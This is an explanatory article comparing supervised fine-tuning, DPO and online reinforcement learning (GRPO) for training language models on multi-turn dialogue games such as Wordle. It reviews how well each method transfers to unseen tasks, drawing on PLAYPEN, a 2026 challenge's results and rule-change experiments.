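# Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and online reinforcement learning for interactive language models: which transfers to unseen tasks

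## Three ways to train a language model on interactions

Supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and online reinforcement learning are three methods for adjusting a large language model after pretraining, its first and longest round of training. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast body of text. It can then continue a document but does not reliably answer questions until it has had further training, called post-training. Post-training now also has to prepare models for work that runs over many turns, because people use them to find products on websites, call tools and read the results, and help users who reveal what they want a little at a time.

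Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to copy recorded successful interactions. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the better behaviour in recorded pairs. In online reinforcement learning (online RL), the model acts, a program or another model scores the result, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Any of the three can raise scores on the tasks that supplied the training data. It is harder to tell whether the gain carries over to tasks the model never trained on, which matters because nobody can build a training environment for everything users will ask.

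### Turns, episodes and rewards

In Wordle, the player has six tries to find a hidden five-letter word, and after each guess learns which letters are in the right place, which belong elsewhere in the word and which are absent. The opening prompt ("guess a five-letter word") gives almost nothing to reason from. In *PLAYPEN*, Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025) built a training environment from fifteen such dialogue games. They stress that these games start out ill-posed, and that the player has to guess and read the replies to get a problem that reasoning can solve. A program called the game master gives each player its instructions, passes messages along, enforces the rules and computes the score.

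*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study of RL for agents, gives the standard formal description of these interactions. Given a task prompt $x$, the model at turn $k$ receives a state $s_k$ (what the environment shows it) and writes a response $a_k$. The environment then returns a number $r_k$, the reward, and moves to the next state. The model, with weights $\theta$, acts as a policy $\pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k, x)$, which assigns a probability to each possible response. A complete run from first prompt to end state is called an episode, trajectory or rollout, and its total reward is $R = \sum_k r_k$. In many tasks, the reward is 0 until the last turn, when it is 1 for success or 0 for failure.

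Much of the older work on post-training dealt with simpler, single-turn tasks. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that an episode in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) consists of one prompt and one answer, and the answer has no effect on the next prompt. In Wordle, a careless first guess changes every position that follows. Training is therefore harder because a reward at the end does not show which turn earned it, and because a model that errs early reaches positions that a better player's records may not contain.

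### Supervised fine-tuning

Suppose the hidden word is "plant" and some capable player wins in three guesses: "crane", "giant", "plant". SFT takes this record and makes each guess more probable in the position where it occurred. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)\right]$$

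Here $D$ is the collection of recorded episodes, $x$ is the opening prompt, $y$ is the tokens the recorded player wrote, $|y|$ is the number of those tokens, and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$. The context $c_t$ is everything before that token: the prompt, the game master's replies and the player's earlier guesses. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $D$. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the RL method GRPO, gives the same objective with the opposite sign.

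The loss excludes the game master's replies, which stay in the context, because a player doesn't need to predict them. Lambert describes two common ways to do this for conversations, training on every assistant turn or only on the last one. Agents that use tools are trained similarly. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), for example, computes the loss on the assistant's tokens and excludes tool outputs.

SFT needs only demonstrations, which can come from people or other models, and the game need not be running during training. Horst and colleagues gathered episodes from a large variety of models on a public leaderboard, discarded the lost and aborted ones, and kept about 7,000 successful ones. However, the training loss treats every token in a successful episode alike, so a lucky opening guess counts as much as the careful deduction that followed. The model also doesn't learn what to avoid, because the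 failed episodes are discarded.

### Direct preference optimisation

DPO brings the defeats back in. Each training example holds a context $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$. The loss that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log q_\theta(y_w) - \beta\log q_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad q_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

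The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, usually taken after SFT. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the positive constant $\beta$ controls how close training keeps the policy to the reference model. The ratio $q_\theta(y)$ measures how much more or less probable the response $y$ has become since training began.

The formula looks arbitrary until one sees where it comes from. RLHF tries to maximise reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. That problem has a known solution: the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divides by a normalising sum $Z(x)$ over all possible responses. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model. But the solution also runs backwards,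 and gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, makes the chance that a judge prefers one response depend only on the difference between the two rewards. $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels, leaving the DPO loss. This cancellation requires both responses in a pair to start from the same context. The derivation covers one response to one prompt, and it fits less well when applied to a whole dialogue, where the other side's messages come between the model's responses.

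At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other, the loss falls to 0.626. Each pair changes the weights in proportion to how badly the model still ranks it. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important, because a version without it could make the language model degenerate. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two terms, so it can also fall while both responses become less probable, which is a known failure of DPO.

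Horst and colleagues built preference pairs from Wordle in two ways. The first pairs a won game with a lost or aborted game that has the same hidden word. The second pairs a better and a worse guess that follow the same history. For example, after guessing "crane", the player knows that the word has an A in the middle and an N after it, and no C, R or E. "Giant" fits these clues, but "crank" reuses C and R, so "giant" is preferred. For the plain version of Wordle, the two methods gave 285 pairs of dialogues and 13,788 pairs of turns.

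Pairs of dialogues don't show which guess lost the game. Pairs of turns isolate one guess, but using them assumes that every move in a won game was good, which Horst and colleagues concede may not hold. *Davinci-Tool* avoids this assumption with extra work. It returns to a decision point, lets the model try different actions there, plays each branch to the end and keeps a pair only if the verified outcomes differ. This yielded 1,150 pairs, compared with 30,395 demonstrations for SFT. DPO therefore needs only a file of pairs, but making good pairs may require a live environment.

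### Group relative policy optimisation

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, is the online RL method in most of the work on interactive models discussed here. It needs an environment that can start the same task several times over and a scorer that can judge the outcome. The current model plays a group of $G$ episodes from one starting point, the scorer gives each a total reward $R_i$, and the method compares each episode with its own group:

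$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{S}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the group's mean reward and $S$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. The result, $\hat{A}_i$, is the episode's advantage, and it applies to every token the model wrote in that episode. Training then maximises the following quantity, averaged over the tokens of each episode, then over the episodes in a group, and then over groups:

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]$$

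where $y_i$ holds the model's tokens in episode $i$ and $\rho_{i,t} = \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid c_{i,t})\,/\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid c_{i,t})$ compares a token's probability now with its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version of the model that played the episode. The clip function confines that ratio to a band of width $\varepsilon$ on either side of 1, which removes the incentive to push a token much further on the strength of one batch. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence from the reference model and $\beta$ the size of the penalty on it. If the model makes a single update per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the ratio is exactly 1 and the clipping does nothing. The update then amounts to raising the probability of tokens from above-average episodes and lowering that of the rest, with the KL penalty pulling back towards the reference.

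GRPO's predecessor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation.

For Wordle, Horst and colleagues had the model play each instance eight times, with some randomness in its choices so that the games would differ, and used the game's own quality score as the reward. To keep the arithmetic simple, let a solved game score 1 and an unsolved one 0, and suppose the model solves two of the eight. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Other counts give other weights:

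| Games solved out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none occurred | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none occurred |

Rare successes and rare failures both have a large effect on the update. However, the method gives every move in an episode the same advantage. A good second guess in a game the model later loses gets the same −0.58 as the mistake that lost the game, and only averaging over many groups can separate good moves from bad ones.

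### When every attempt fails

The top row of the table shows the method's weakness. If all eight games fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes only the KL term. (The formula strictly gives zero divided by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.) Eight successes have the same effect, but by then the model has little left to learn.

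A model that solves a task 10% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 43% of groups. At a success rate of 1%, the figure is 92%. Larger groups lower that to 85% with 16 attempts and 53% with the 64 that *DeepSeekMath* used. A graded score, which gives partial credit for getting close, can also distinguish between failed attempts. If the task is scored only as pass or fail, larger groups don't help a model that never succeeds.

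Liu and colleagues encountered both versions of the problem with one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its success rate was near zero in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and in SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. That was enough for RL to start learning in WebShop, where 20 steps raised the rate to 34.4%. In SciWorld the rate stayed near zero even after extensive RL, so they used a warm start, a round of SFT before RL, with expert demonstrations from SciWorld and the model's own episodes from WebShop and a third environment. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL post-training, describes a similar case in which a short SFT pass over a few hundred well-formed examples was enough for some attempts to pass and others to fail, which gave RL a signal to learn from.

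*DeepSeekMath* found that RL improved the accuracy of the model's majority answer over many samples, but did not increase the share of problems it could solve at least once in those samples. The paper interprets this as RL increasing the frequency of correct answers the model could already produce, without adding to its fundamental abilities. The result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model on two sets of maths problems, so it may not generalise, but it suggests why the starting policy matters so much to what RL can achieve.

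### Offline or online, imitation or reward

Comparisons between SFT and RL often run two separate differences together. One is about where the data come from. Offline training uses a fixed collection; online training has the current model produce new episodes as it goes. The other is about what the update does with the data. Imitation raises the probability of a target, while a reward or preference method weighs better against worse and pushes down as well as up. All four combinations exist:

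| | Imitation | Reward or preference |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | SFT; rejection sampling fine-tuning | DPO |
| Online | Online rejection sampling; on-policy distillation | GRPO; PPO |

Rejection sampling fine-tuning samples answers from the model after SFT, keeps the correct ones and trains on them by imitation. The online version samples new answers from the current model instead. On-policy distillation samples responses from the model being trained and moves its token probabilities towards those of a teacher model. The table's columns are less distinct than they look, because keeping only winning episodes for SFT, as Horst and colleagues did, already uses the reward once, as a filter.

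*DeepSeekMath* tried to test the two differences separately, using a 1.3-billion-parameter model on two maths benchmarks. Online rejection sampling matched the offline version early in training and did much better later. The paper's explanation is that the model being trained gives much the same answers as the SFT model at first, but increasingly different ones later. GRPO beat online rejection sampling, which reinforces all correct answers equally and never penalises a wrong one. This second comparison is less clean, because GRPO also took its scores from a trained reward model while rejection sampling used a plain check of the answer. The problems were single-turn, so the results are not evidence about interaction. They still make it likely that both differences matter, and an experiment that compares SFT on other models' games with GRPO changes both at once.

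"On-policy" describes data that the model being trained produced at or near its current state, and it is a matter of degree. In the DPO recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, both responses come from the reference model, so the data are on-policy at the first step and become less so as the trained model changes. The DPO pairs in Horst and colleagues' experiments were off-policy from the start because they came from a pool of many models' games. Even large-scale online RL can use episodes that are an update or two old. The degree matters because a model that trains on its own outputs is exposed to its own mistakes, and seems to forget less of what it knew.

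### How unseen is an unseen task?

Researchers use "generalisation" for tests that differ a great deal in difficulty. It helps to keep four levels apart.

The mildest kind of unseen task is a new instance of a game used in training, such as the same game with a different hidden word. Horst and colleagues trained on seven of their games, including the word-describing game Taboo and three variants of Wordle, and generated new instances of all seven for what they call the in-domain test. A model that has learned the format and some decent tactics should do well on this test.

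The next kind of test keeps the game recognisable but changes a rule the model may have learned to treat as fixed. For example, the words might have six letters, or the symbol for a correct letter might now mark an absent one. A model that reads the instructions can adjust, while one that has memorised a routine will carry on with it. Horst and colleagues could have made such a test by keeping one of the Wordle variants out of training.

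Other tests use new games and environments, with different goals, moves and information. Horst and colleagues held back eight games, including Codenames and several map-navigation tasks. Liu and colleagues trained in one of four environments at a time and tested in the other three. Some of these environments are more alike than others. They describe SciWorld as a harder extension of ALFWorld, a household simulator, while Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes on a grid.

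General benchmarks differ most from the training tasks, and most of them involve no interaction. Horst and colleagues used MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard to test knowledge and reasoning, and IFEval to test instruction following. After training a model on word games, researchers can usually hope only to avoid lowering these scores, so an unchanged score can count as a good result.

Papers use the labels "in-domain" and "out-of-domain" differently. *DeepSeekMath* counts Chinese-language maths tests as out-of-domain for a model whose RL used questions related to two English maths benchmarks. Liu and colleagues would call shopping on eBay in-domain for a model that trained on Amazon. A claim that a method "generalises out of domain" therefore means little unless the reader knows what kind of change the test involved. "Unseen" also means only that a task was absent from the post-training data. Pretraining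 text contains a lot of Wordle advice, so a model may do well at a held-out game partly because it has read about it.

### How developers combine the methods

Developers of large models rarely use only one method. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a fairly typical sequence for Super, the larger of its two models, with 120 billion parameters. The team trains the model with two stages of SFT, then a joint round of RL. In the RL round, the model makes 16 attempts at each prompt. Depending on the prompt, either a program that checks the answer or a reward model that stands in for human judgement scores the attempts. After 120 steps, the team copies the model and trains the copies as specialists. The specialist for agent work trains with GRPO on command-line, software-engineering and search tasks, and a single attempt may run for up to two hours.

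The last step puts the specialists' skills back into one model by on-policy distillation. The student, the same 120-step model, writes a response. The specialist for that subject then assigns a probability to each token, and the student shifts its own probabilities towards the specialist's. This gives a training signal for every token without a verifier, even when no attempt succeeds. Scores on some benchmarks peaked within a few steps and then declined, so the team split the distillation into two stages and put the subjects that peaked quickly in the first.

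The methods also share material. For a finance agent that searches company filings, NVIDIA's team had teacher models solve questions in the same environment later used for RL and evaluation, and assigned each question to the SFT or RL pool by its measured difficulty. Because so many stages depend on one another, a finished model of this kind is poor evidence about which method transfers. Smaller experiments that hold the starting model and the tasks fixed are more useful for comparing the methods.

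Lambert's textbook survey of 2026 training recipes finds that they still vary widely and that laboratories disagree about distillation. The Nemotron sequence has no separate DPO stage, and *What Broke & Why* reports that developers often skip preference tuning for agents and for tasks with checkable answers. However, *Davinci-Tool* still uses DPO for agent training, applying it after SFT and using no online RL.

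## The 2026 LM Playschool Challenge: tests on hidden games

The organisers of the 2026 LM Playschool Challenge gave outside teams the PLAYPEN games to train on, then tested their models on games the teams had never seen. Teams could start from any model and modify it however they liked. The organisers recommended the open-weight Qwen3.5 models (0.8 to 27 billion parameters), supplied game transcripts and example training scripts, and listed multi-turn reinforcement learning among the ideas to try. After the 5 July deadline, they ran the submissions on a private set of games and compared each with its base model.

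Teams could not tune their methods on the hidden games used for scoring, which makes the challenge a stricter test of transfer than most published experiments. The comparison between methods is much less controlled, because the teams also differed in base model, data and effort.

### The official results

The results appear in Li's *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (2026), a report on one of the entries. Each model has a clemscore on two hidden sets. The clemscore is the average share of episodes the model plays without breaking the rules, multiplied by the average quality of those episodes. The in-domain set has 1,272 episodes, mostly from games in the public training data. The out-of-domain set has 360 episodes from eight game families outside that data. Most of these are new games, such as Blackjack and the Tower of Hanoi, but the set also includes variants of Wordle and of Clean Up, a game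 from the in-domain set, so it mixes changed rules with new tasks.

The figures in brackets give the change from the same model before the team trained it.

| Entry | Base model | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Untrained* | 2B | 13.41 | 3.72 |
| DAIR sft-dpo-v2 | 2B | 50.75 (+37.34) | 14.56 (+10.84) |
| DAIR sft-v1 | 2B | 46.57 (+33.16) | 15.62 (+11.90) |
| CityUoL GuidePlay | 2B | 46.26 (+32.85) | 10.25 (+6.53) |
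| playornotplay (Li) | 2B | 41.17 (+27.76) | 7.88 (+4.16) |
| *Untrained* | 4B | 34.02 | 17.99 |
| Bentel iter_3 | 4B | 37.76 (+3.74) | 16.60 (−1.39) |
| Bentel iter | 4B | 37.41 (+3.39) | 16.60 (−1.39) |
| Bentel iter_2 | 4B | 31.97 (−2.05) | 10.19 (−7.80) |
| *Untrained* | 9B | 41.12 | 24.91 |
| LLP llp-final | 9B | 59.23 (+18.11) | 22.09 (−2.82) |
| Dialogue Architects | 9B | 43.12 (+2.00) | 23.37 (−1.54) |
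| BSU-SLIM | 9B | 39.64 (−1.48) | 15.18 (−9.73) |
| *Untrained* | 27B | 64.34 | 43.51 |
| SLED-BSU | 27B | 56.36 (−7.98) | 30.02 (−13.49) |

Out-of-domain scores rose for all four entries built on the 2B model and fell for all seven built on larger models. These eleven results aren't independent, since they come from eight teams and two of the Bentel entries have the same out-of-domain score to two decimals. Four of the seven larger models improved in-domain, so failed training can't explain all of the out-of-domain losses. LLP's 9B model, for example, came within about five points of the untrained 27B model in-domain, but its out-of-domain score still fell.

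The 2B gains also look smaller beside the larger base models, which did better on unfamiliar games without any further training. Li's trained 2B model just passed the untrained 9B model in-domain, 41.17 to 41.12, but scored 7.88 against 24.91 out-of-domain. The best trained 2B model reached 15.62 out-of-domain, still below the untrained 4B model.

### Why only the smallest model gained

A floor effect is part of the answer. The 2B model started at 3.72, so it could lose at most 3.72 points, while the 27B model could lose 43.51. The 2B model also had more basic skills left to learn. Before training, it completed no episode without breaking the rules on seven of the sixteen in-domain games. Such a model can gain a lot by learning to give short answers in the required format, which larger models already do much more often. Some of that learning should help in any game with a strict format.

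The floor cannot explain why the larger models got worse. The 9B model, at 24.91, had plenty of room to improve. Two small SFT experiments that Li ran on the 4B model suggest that imitation may be the cause, because it can damage a policy that can already play. The 4B model's clemscore on the public development set was 40.75 before training. One pass over 700 successful episodes recorded from other models cut it to 24.36. In a separate run, Li trained the 4B model on 303 of its own winning dialogues, and it scored 35.06. This was higher than in the first run but still below the score before training, and the two runs used different amounts of data.

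The way teams chose their models may have made this worse. Across the eleven entries, Li found that the public score, which every team could compute, had a correlation of 0.93 with the hidden in-domain score but only 0.30 with the out-of-domain score. A team that kept the version with the best public score was therefore selecting for performance on familiar games and had little warning when transfer declined.

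### One team with and without DPO

DAIR's two entries come closest to a comparison of methods. Li describes the first as SFT only, and the name of the second indicates SFT followed by DPO. The second scored 4.18 points higher in-domain and 1.06 points lower out-of-domain. The SFT stage may also have changed between "v1" and "v2", so DPO may not be the only difference.

A one-point gap out-of-domain is too small to show that one model is better. The clemscore averages quality over games, even if the model played only a few episodes of some, so a single episode can noticeably change the score. Li's Mastermind figures (15% of episodes played, with a quality of 33.33) are consistent with a model that played three of twenty episodes and won one. A second win would have raised its out-of-domain score by about 0.85. DAIR's second version seems to have been better at familiar games, but there is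 no clear evidence that it was any better at unfamiliar ones.

### SFT, then DPO on single turns

Li's own entry shows each stage's contribution in more detail, though mostly on a public development set of only 67 episodes. The first stage, SFT on successful episodes, raised the clemscore from 13.05 to 43.85. It used 9,522 episodes, with at most 700 from any one game. Most of the rise came from obeying the rules, as the share of episodes played rose from 31% to 84%, while quality rose from 42 to 52.

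Plain Wordle didn't benefit. The model still repeated guesses that the game master had just rejected. In one episode it correctly worked out that R and N were in the right places, then guessed "ringer", which ended the game because it has six letters.

A program can detect such errors, so Li used them to build DPO pairs. In each pair, the preferred reply is a good one from a won Wordle game, and the dispreferred reply is a copy with one defect, such as repeating the previous guess or cutting the new guess to four letters. Because the history and nearly all the text are identical, the training signal falls on the few tokens that differ.

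The first round of DPO used 1,905 pairs of these two types and raised the clemscore by 2.98, to 46.83. This gain is modest but probably not just noise, because three evaluations of identical weights differed by at most 0.74 and a controlled repeat of the round gained 1.49. Two later rounds, one on invalid words and doubled answers and one on pairs from the model's own games, each helped in one series of evaluations and hurt in the other.

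By contrast, whole-dialogue DPO from the same SFT model lowered the clemscore to 12.35, slightly below the model's score before any training. Li paired entire successful dialogues with failed ones that had the same opening message, 3,973 pairs in all. The model began writing chatty introductions before its moves, which broke the format in Wordle, Codenames and other games. When Li restricted the preferred dialogues to those from six stronger models, the score recovered only to 25.76.

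A pair of dialogues doesn't show which move decided the game, so DPO may have learned differences in writing style instead. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the turn-level pairs came only from Wordle and had artificial errors, while the dialogue pairs came from many games and had real failures. A fair test would use both kinds of pair, built from the same episodes.

Before submitting, Li scaled the whole learned update down to 85% of its size to protect the model's general abilities. The overall score on static benchmarks was 44.14, almost the same as the base model's 44.24, but some individual scores changed a lot. Big-Bench Hard rose from 0 to 30.47, which looks more like a fixed formatting problem than new reasoning ability, and the instruction-following test IFEval fell from 68.52 to 51.85. Scaling also undid some of the repair. Before scaling, the model followed the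 rules in all three public episodes of plain Wordle, though it won none. After scaling, all three episodes ended early because the model made guesses of the wrong length.

### Where the transfer went

On the hidden in-domain games, the largest gains came in map navigation, ImageGame (in which one player describes a grid for another to draw) and AdventureGame (a text adventure). Li's DPO stages did not include these games, so the gains probably came from SFT. The official in-domain score understates the progress on games because five of its 21 components are static benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro. On the sixteen games alone, the score of Li's model would rise from about 6.7 to 40.2.

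Three Wordle variants account for 82.5% of the score increases on out-of-domain games. When the clemscore is recomputed from the other ten configurations, the untrained model scores about 3.6 and the trained one about 3.2, so the apparent transfer to new games disappears.

Even the transfer to the variants is hard to interpret. The organisers tested only the final model, and the SFT data included three versions of Wordle, so DPO's contribution is unknown. The model also did better on two of the unseen variants than on the versions it had trained on. With a clue, for example, it won 37% of episodes in the unseen variant and 10% in the trained version.

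After SFT, the model followed the rules less often in several other games. The share of episodes it played by the rules fell from 100% to 3% in Chronicle and from 80% to 25% in Blackjack. Together with the drop on IFEval, this suggests that the model lost some of its ability to follow new instructions as it learned the formats of the training games.

### An entry that used SFT throughout

Huq and Madhyastha (2026), in *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good*, describe the CityUoL entry, which applied SFT to the 2B model in stages. SFT on whole successful episodes raised the share of public validation episodes played from 29% to 86%, and quality from 42 to 53. They then split the same episodes into about 106,000 single decisions and trained the model to produce only the next reply. The share played barely changed, but quality rose to 64. They conclude that a model learns to take part in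 a game from whole episodes and to make decisions from single turns.

The averages make the evidence for that division look stronger than it is. The first stage computed the loss on all tokens, including the game master's messages, so part of the later gain may come from excluding those messages. The turn-level stage gave most short, clean replies a weight of 1.00 and most long ones 0.85. The clemscore was 53.32 with these weights but 46.18 in a control with equal weights, barely above the 45.76 from training on whole episodes. It would be surprising if a 15% lower weight on long replies added seven points. Each figure comes from a single training run, and large variation between runs seems at least as likely an explanation.

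In the final version, a larger model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 1,000 of the training examples for quality. It also wrote faulty versions of correct replies, which were used for 100 exercises in repairing an answer. Training on this material and 30,000 ordinary examples gave a clemscore of 57.12, compared with 54.71 for a matched run without the added material.

This SFT-only model beat Li's SFT-and-DPO model on both hidden sets. The two SFT-only entries, from CityUoL and DAIR, differ by 5.37 points out-of-domain, about five times the gap between DAIR's versions with and without DPO. On this base model, how a team carried out SFT apparently mattered more for transfer than whether it added DPO.

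### Did any entry use online RL?

None of the four 2B entries is known to have used online reinforcement learning. Huq and Madhyastha state that they did not explore it. Li intended to use it, and for a while believed that the submitted model had been trained with GRPO on Wordle, but a software fault had frozen the weights. The log showed 16.8 million trainable parameters and healthy gradients, but the KL divergence from the reference model stayed at exactly zero for all 54 steps, which cannot happen if a policy is changing. After fixing the fault, Li ran GRPO again from a slightly different SFT model and gained 1.48 points on the development set, but that version was never tested on the hidden games.

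The evidence on the larger entries comes mainly from model cards, the descriptions that developers publish alongside a model's weights. None of the relevant cards names a team from the results table. One card, *SCoRe-Qwen3.5-9B (PLAYPEN, single-player)*, describes an online RL run for the challenge. The 9B model played each game twice and earned extra reward for doing better the second time. It received +1 for a win, 0 for a loss and −1 for breaking a rule. Training covered five single-player games and took 105 updates. The model may or may not be one of the three 9B entries, and its card gives no scores.

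The same developer later released three 9B models, one trained with SFT, one with RL from the base model, and one with SFT followed by RL. Comparing them would be useful, but Valhari14's *Learning in Interaction* reports no results and describes the experiments as exploratory, with ten test episodes per game.

Other model cards can be matched to entries with more confidence. *Qwen3.5-27B-sft-ep1*, by Diginyx, describes SFT on games the 27B model itself had won, using a University of Michigan computing cluster. It probably corresponds to SLED-BSU, since that is the only 27B entry and SLED is also the name of a Michigan research group. If so, training on the model's own successes did not prevent a loss of 13.49 points out-of-domain. However, Diginyx loads the model at reduced numerical precision, which could account for some of the loss. Diginyx also pairs the model with a second one that helps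 choose each move.

The 4B case is more speculative because it infers how the entries were trained from a resemblance between scores. harshavaishnav's *Qwen3.5-4B LoRA SFT for the LM Playschool Challenge* reports that SFT raised the public clemscore by 0.7 and lowered the static score by 4. A hosting site's summary, *harshavaishnav/DPO*, describes a DPO model by the same developer that improved on both. Bentel was the only team with 4B entries. Its iter_2 lost 3.96 points on the static benchmarks and the other two gained 2.94, which would fit one SFT model and two DPO models. If so, DPO applied directly to the base model did far less harm out-of-domain than SFT, with a loss of 1.39 points against 7.80.

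One submission package, myzleo's *LM Playpen Submission*, avoids the choice between the methods by leaving the 9B policy unchanged and training a separate model to score its candidate moves during play. It remains unknown what LLP did to gain 18 points in-domain, and no result in the official table can be attributed to online RL.

### Which games teach which

The challenge entries trained on many games at once, so their results don't show which games any transfer came from. In *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*, Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train 15 copies of the 4B model, each on 585 successful transcripts of a single role, such as the clue-giver in Taboo. Each copy then played all 15 roles, with a 27B model as its partner in games that needed one.

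Training on games about grids and rooms transferred best, including to word games. A copy of the model trained to draw a grid from another player's instructions gained 47 points on a 100-point scale at asking questions in GuessWhat, a game of finding a hidden word through yes-or-no questions. The copy trained to ask those questions did not beat the untrained model. Transfer sometimes worked in only one direction. Training as the instruction-giver in ImageGame added 20 points at describing grids in ReferenceGame, where a partner has to pick the right grid out of three, but training to describe grids in ReferenceGame lowered the score for giving instructions in ImageGame by 12.9 points.

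Momentè and colleagues also tried to predict transfer between two kinds of training by measuring how similarly they changed the model's weights, but mostly failed. For example, training on each of the two roles in Taboo changed the weights in similar ways, yet training on either role lowered the score on the other by about 13 points.

Some of the apparent transfer is a floor effect again. All 15 copies, whatever their training, gained between 77 and 90 points at answering yes or no in GuessWhat, so the base model must have been failing that role for some simple reason that almost any SFT removes. The ranking of games is also provisional, because it rests on one base model and about 20 test instances per role, and a single instance can move a score by five points. Momentè and colleagues chose their sources of transfer for having the highest scores on the tests, which guaranteed that those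 sources would beat the 1,000 random selections they were compared with on the same tests.

Neither of the copies trained as Wordle guessers improved on the untrained model at either version of the game. Similarly, Li's first stage of SFT left the quality of plain Wordle at zero. Winning transcripts contain the right guesses but often omit the elimination of letters that led to them, so copying the guesses may not be enough for a model to learn how to eliminate letters.

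## Changed rules and matched data: does imitation only memorise?

The Playschool entries differed in too many ways to show whether imitation itself caused the losses on hidden games. A more controlled test starts SFT and RL from the same model, trains both under one set of rules, and then changes a rule. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, and its title became a common summary of how the two methods differ. Later experiments have mostly kept SFT and changed its training data, with quite different results. All of this evidence concerns SFT and online RL, not DPO.

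### A card game and a street map

Chu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images, on two tasks. In GeneralPoints, a card game, the model sees four playing cards and must write a formula that equals 24, using each card's number exactly once. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the changed version, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand includes at least one of these cards. The prompt states which rule applies.

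Suppose the hand is an ace, a 3, a king and a 6, with the ace counting as 1. Under the training rule the king is worth 10, and one solution is

$$10 \times 3 - 6 \times 1 = 24$$

Under the new rule the king is worth 13. The same pattern now gives 13 × 3 − 6 × 1 = 33, so the model needs a different one, such as

$$(13 - 1) \times 6 \div 3 = 24$$

A model can fail this hand in two ways, and the success rate doesn't show which one occurred. It may ignore the new rule and write the first formula again, or it may count the king as 13 but fail to find a formula because no number above 10 came up in training.

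The other task, V-IRL, is a navigation environment with real street views. The model follows written directions to a destination, choosing one action at a time. In training it turns by naming a compass direction, such as "northwest", but under the new rule it has to use "left", "right", "slightly left" or "slightly right". Each task has a text version and a picture version.

Chu and colleagues gave both methods the same warm start, then put equal computation into either more SFT or RL with PPO, always under the training rule. They plot the scores under that rule as curves, without exact figures. SFT did well there except on the picture version of the card game, where it never caught up with RL, even in ten further runs with other settings. Under the new rules, the two methods' scores moved in opposite directions. The figures are percentages of hands solved for the card game and of correct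 steps for navigation.

| Test under the new rule | Shared starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, pictures | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, pictures | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL's gains on the card game were small, and the RL-trained model still failed 85% of the hands in the text version. SFT had a larger effect in the opposite direction, removing most of the starting model's ability to play under the new rules.

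The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% in navigation could come from the model using the wrong words for turns, which is a simpler explanation than it forgetting how to follow directions. The sample routes begin with a turn, and two wrong attempts at a step end the route. A model that gives a compass direction where the rules allow only "left" and "right" would therefore fail at the first step and never reach the "forward" steps, which are the same under both rules. In one such failure that Chu and colleagues print, the instruction was to turn right to face northwest, and the model chose "northwest" even though "right" was among the permitted actions.

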